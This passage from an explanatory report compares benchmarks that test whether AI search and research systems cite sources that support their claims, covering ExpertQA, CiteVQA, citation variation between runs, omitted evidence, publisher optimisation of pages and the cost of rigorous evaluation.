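| ALCE | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| ExpertQA | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Trust-Score | Yes | – | Partly | – | Partly | – | – |
| DeepResearch Bench | Yes | – | ? | ? | ? | – | – |
| AA-Omniscience | – | – | Yes | – | Partly | – | – |
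| SourceBench | – | – | Partly | Yes | – | – | – |
| DRACO | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| CiteVQA | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | – | Partly |

Under truth, "partly" mostly means that testers compare the answer with a stored one. Under calibration, it mostly means that the score rewards declining to answer but doesn't use stated confidence. The marks for DeepResearch Bench are based on a short description by Sharma and Suchdev (2026) in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, and those for DRACO are based on one by Rao and colleagues. A question mark means the description doesn't settle the point.

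No benchmark in the table has a "yes" for causal use, reader reliance or traceability. Researchers have measured all three, through the planting tests, the reliance experiments and the tracing of errors through agents' notes. But they used different systems and questions, so the results can't be combined with a system's benchmark scores.

### ExpertQA

Malaviya and colleagues recruited 484 specialists, each with formal education and at least three years' work in their field. The specialists wrote 2,177 questions across 32 fields. Some asked how to stage and treat a particular oesophageal cancer, or whether a court can consider illegally obtained evidence. Six systems from 2023 answered the questions, including GPT-4 without search, versions of GPT-4 that searched before or after answering, and Bing Chat.

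The person who had asked each question rated the answer's usefulness, then judged whether each sentence was relevant and correct, whether it needed a citation, and whether its source was reliable and supported it. Finally, they corrected the answer.

Specialists found 87 to 89 per cent of GPT-4's answers from memory useful, compared with 73 to 80 per cent for Bing Chat and the systems that searched first. But more than 60 per cent of the pages that GPT-4 cited from memory had the wrong content. Across all systems, specialists called just over half of the claims definitely correct. About 35 per cent of claims in medicine and 31 per cent in law lacked full support. Around 51 per cent of medical claims cited a source that the specialist did not rate "reliable" (including those rated "somewhat reliable"), and one answer about breast cancer cited a comment on a blog.

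ExpertQA had only one specialist judge each answer. The researchers checked samples from medicine and engineering themselves and, for most kinds of judgement, agreed with the specialists more than 85 per cent of the time. A larger gap is that ExpertQA leaves out every question a system declined to answer. One of the systems that searched before answering declined 38 per cent of its questions, and ExpertQA doesn't reward it for caution or penalise it for being unhelpful.

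### CiteVQA

CiteVQA has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files, which average 41 pages. A model has to answer each question and give the coordinates of a box around each paragraph, table or figure it relies on. Ma and colleagues hid these elements one at a time from a strong model, and labelled an element crucial if the model could no longer answer without it. They also dropped questions that a model could answer without any document.

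An answer passes if:

correctness ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

A model judge scores correctness and relevance out of 5. Relevance measures how well the boxed regions support the answer. Recall is the share of crucial elements that the tested model boxed. A box counts if the area it shares with the element is at least half of the area the two cover together.

| Model | Average answer mark (out of 100) | Crucial pages cited | Crucial elements boxed | Answers that pass |
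|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 87.9% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4% | 31.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9% | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8% | 11.3% | 22.5% |

A test that scored only the answers would have found almost no difference between the first three models. The breakdown of failures is a better guide to how often right answers had wrong citations than the gap between the second column and the last, which compares an average mark with a pass rate. Citations to the wrong page or element made up 35 to 52 per cent of failures, depending on the model, and badly drawn boxes made up at most 5 per cent. The rest, roughly half, were wrong answers.

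A model that draws the wrong box may still have used the right evidence. In one case, GPT-5.4 correctly gave a contractor's hourly rate as $170 but boxed a different table that lists it as $145, so it can't have taken the answer from that table. In another, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but its boxes were blank or incomplete, which suggests it had trouble with coordinates. *DocAttriBench* (2026) also asks for coordinates, whereas *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) proposes having models quote the evidence and software find the quotation on the page.

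Most of the models received shrunken page images. Halving the number of pixels cut Qwen3-VL-235B's pass rate from 22.5 to 11.8 per cent, while its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. Some of the gap between open and proprietary models may therefore come from image resolution.

Ma and colleagues hid evidence only while building CiteVQA, not while testing the 20 models. The benchmark therefore identifies the evidence a strong model needed to answer each question, but not the evidence the tested models used.

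### Variation between runs

Benchmarks often ask each question once and treat the result as the system's behaviour. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) instead sent the same queries to three search products every day for nine days, with 200 queries each on bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear. For every pair of answers to the same query, Sielinski divided the number of websites that both answers cited by the number that at least one of them cited.

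The median was 0.29 to 0.31 for Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity, depending on the topic. On average, a Gemini answer cited ten or eleven websites and shared about five of them with another answer to the same query. Changes to the web explain little of this variation. When Sielinski repeated the running-gear queries every ten minutes for about four hours, the share of Gemini's citations to *Runner's World* still ranged from 5.3 to 7.7 per cent.

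Even a margin of error can mislead if it is based on a single day. On the first of nine days, *National Geographic* received 3.2 per cent of Gemini's citations about bird feeders, with a margin of 2.4 to 4.2 per cent. Its average over all nine days was 0.5 per cent.

Research agents also vary in the sources they use and the conclusions they reach. Sharma and Suchdev had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, 18 times each, under three slightly different prompts. On average, two reports by the agent built on an OpenAI model shared 44 per cent of their sources, compared with 5 per cent for the agent built on an Anthropic model. Using similar sources didn't guarantee the same conclusion. When told to pay special attention to growth, the OpenAI-based agent named Microsoft the better business overall in three of six reports and made no overall choice in the other three.

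Neither study checked whether the sources supported the claims, and two different sets of sources can support an answer equally well. Running each question once on a large benchmark can give a good estimate of the average support rate, but it can't show whether the same questions fail every time. A rate of 90 per cent could mean that each question has a one-in-ten chance of failing, or that a tenth of the questions always fail. Asking again could help only in the first case. Testers would have to ask each question several times to tell the two cases apart.

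### Evidence that the answer leaves out

Support scores check whether citations support the claims in an answer, so they don't penalise omissions. A system that finds two guidelines and cites only the outdated one can get full marks. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes related failures in which an agent ignores evidence it has already retrieved, stops searching too early, or relies on the first source it finds without reconciling it with one that disagrees. Support scores can miss all of these.

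It is hard to tell how often systems fail to cite important evidence. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 43 per cent of the relevant web pages in their experiments received no citation. But many of these pages may have had little to add. In a separate set of 949 uncited pages, each paired with a page that the system had cited for the same query, a language model judged that 65.5 per cent lacked information the query needed. Another 23.6 per cent had technical problems that could have prevented the system from reading them. Only about 11 per cent seemed readable and relevant but were still not cited.

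Testers can measure omissions more reliably when they know in advance which evidence matters, as in CiteVQA. But a model can still pass CiteVQA while omitting crucial evidence, because the judge only needs to approve the regions it did cite. On questions that needed several documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview boxed only 55.3 per cent of the crucial elements but passed 71.6 per cent of the time.

Conflicting sources create the same problem, since an answer that cites only one side can be fully supported. The choice of criteria can also decide the conclusion. In the growth-focused reports that ranked Microsoft and Alphabet on growth, the OpenAI agent put Microsoft first because its growth was less risky or more predictable, while the Anthropic agent put Alphabet first because it was growing faster. A support score would not show this disagreement, even if every figure in both sets of reports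 were correct and well cited.

Current benchmarks rarely cover follow-up questions or languages other than English. ExpertQA and CiteVQA score standalone questions, so they don't test whether a system that has given an adult's drug dose changes the dose and the source when the reader adds "And for a child?" ExpertQA reflects the needs of English speakers, and CiteVQA covers only English and Chinese documents.

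### Adapting to the measure

A citation that brings readers is worth money to a publisher, so publishers have a reason to change their pages. Tian and colleagues built a program called AgentGEO to help them. It compares a page that an AI search engine has not cited with one that the engine did cite, and diagnoses the likely reason. It then edits a copy of the uncited page and tries again until the engine cites the copy or the program reaches a limit.

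AgentGEO changed about 5 per cent of the content and raised citation rates by 15 to 40 per cent, according to the paper's abstract (over 40, according to the introduction). These are relative increases, so a page cited for 50 out of 100 queries would then be cited for about 58 to 70. Some of the edits should help readers too, such as repairing a broken page or moving the answer nearer the top. But the program's test of success is whether the engine cites the page, and a publisher could use the same method on a page that is wrong. The more publishers do this, the less readers can infer about a page's quality from a citation.

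Developers can also adapt to a benchmark by having a system copy its sources or by selecting answers with the same scorer that will grade them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that models may have been trained on some of CiteVQA's public documents, and they plan a private set of newer ones. Private questions make adaptation harder, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the benchmark for mistakes.

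### A joint report on 1,000 claims

Separate scores for support, truth and causal use don't show how many claims pass all three tests. To count those, testers have to apply every test to the same claims. In this invented report, a claim is "sensitive" if changing the fact in its cited source makes the system change the claim or stop citing that source for it.

| Claims remaining after each test | Number | Share of all claims | Share of the previous row |
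|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 1,000 | 100% | |
| Cited | 880 | 88% | 88% |
| Also supported | 790 | 79% | 90% |
| Also true | 750 | 75% | 95% |
| Also sensitive | 640 | 64% | 85% |

The company could truthfully advertise that sources support 90 per cent of its cited claims, even though only 64 per cent of all its claims pass every test.

Testers could not work out the 64 per cent from separate totals. Suppose they knew only that, of 1,000 claims, 880 were cited, 790 supported, 850 true and 700 sensitive, with only cited claims counted as supported or sensitive. If the failures overlapped as little as possible, 120 claims would fail for having no citation, another 90 for lacking support, another 180 for not being sensitive and another 150 for being false, leaving 460 that passed. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 700 would pass. The share passing all four tests could be anywhere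 from 46 to 70 per cent.

The sensitivity test can mislead when the model can answer correctly without the source. A system that can already answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany should not switch to Bonn because someone altered one page. If it still answers Berlin and cites the altered page, it fails the test, even though it may have used the original page for its first answer. A system that accepted every altered page would score higher on this test than one that rejected false alterations.

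Testers can reduce this problem by first asking the questions without documents. Suppose the system can state 300 of the 750 supported and true claims from memory. If 210 of those 300 and 430 of the other 450 are sensitive, the rates are 70 and 96 per cent. Of the 110 claims that failed the last test, 90 would then be claims the system could state from memory. The other 20 may have failed because a second document contained the same fact.

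### What would justify each label, and at what cost?

ExpertQA's specialists earned 15 dollars an hour to judge claims and spent an average of 13.83 minutes on each answer, which contained an average of 5.79 claims. At that rate, judging 1,000 claims takes about 40 hours and costs about 600 dollars. It would cost about 6,000 dollars at 150 dollars an hour, which may be closer to what a doctor or lawyer would charge. Automatic checks are cheaper, but the one that Malaviya and colleagues tried in 2023 was poor at finding false claims, with an F1 score of 0.12 for incorrect claims compared with 0.92 for correct ones.

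Developers who want to call a system trustworthy would have to state a contract and test the system against it on questions like those its readers ask. Specialists would judge whether each claim is supported and whether it is true, and the score would also count the questions the system declined. Asking each question three times would raise the cost of judging to about $1,800 at the lower rate or $18,000 at the higher one. The developers would also need a reliance experiment in which half the participants use a deliberately worsened version of the system. Paying 300 participants $15 an hour for 20 minutes each would add $1,500.

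To call the citations interpretable, testers would need up to three more runs for each claim: one with the cited fact changed, one with an irrelevant change and one with no documents. If a run costs 5 cents on a simple retrieval system and 2 dollars on a research agent, testing 1,000 claims would cost up to 150 dollars on the first and 6,000 dollars on the second. Access is a bigger obstacle than money, because testers have to control the documents the system reads, and outsiders usually can't do that with a commercial product. These runs would test only the citations, so any reasoning the system displays would need separate tests.

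Scoring more answers can't establish accountability. Once it is clear which organisation must answer for mistakes, and to whom, an outside auditor could follow 50 real complaints and record how the organisation dealt with each one. At two hours per complaint, this would take 100 hours. The organisation would probably spend far more time, since it has to keep the records and employ people with the authority to act on them.
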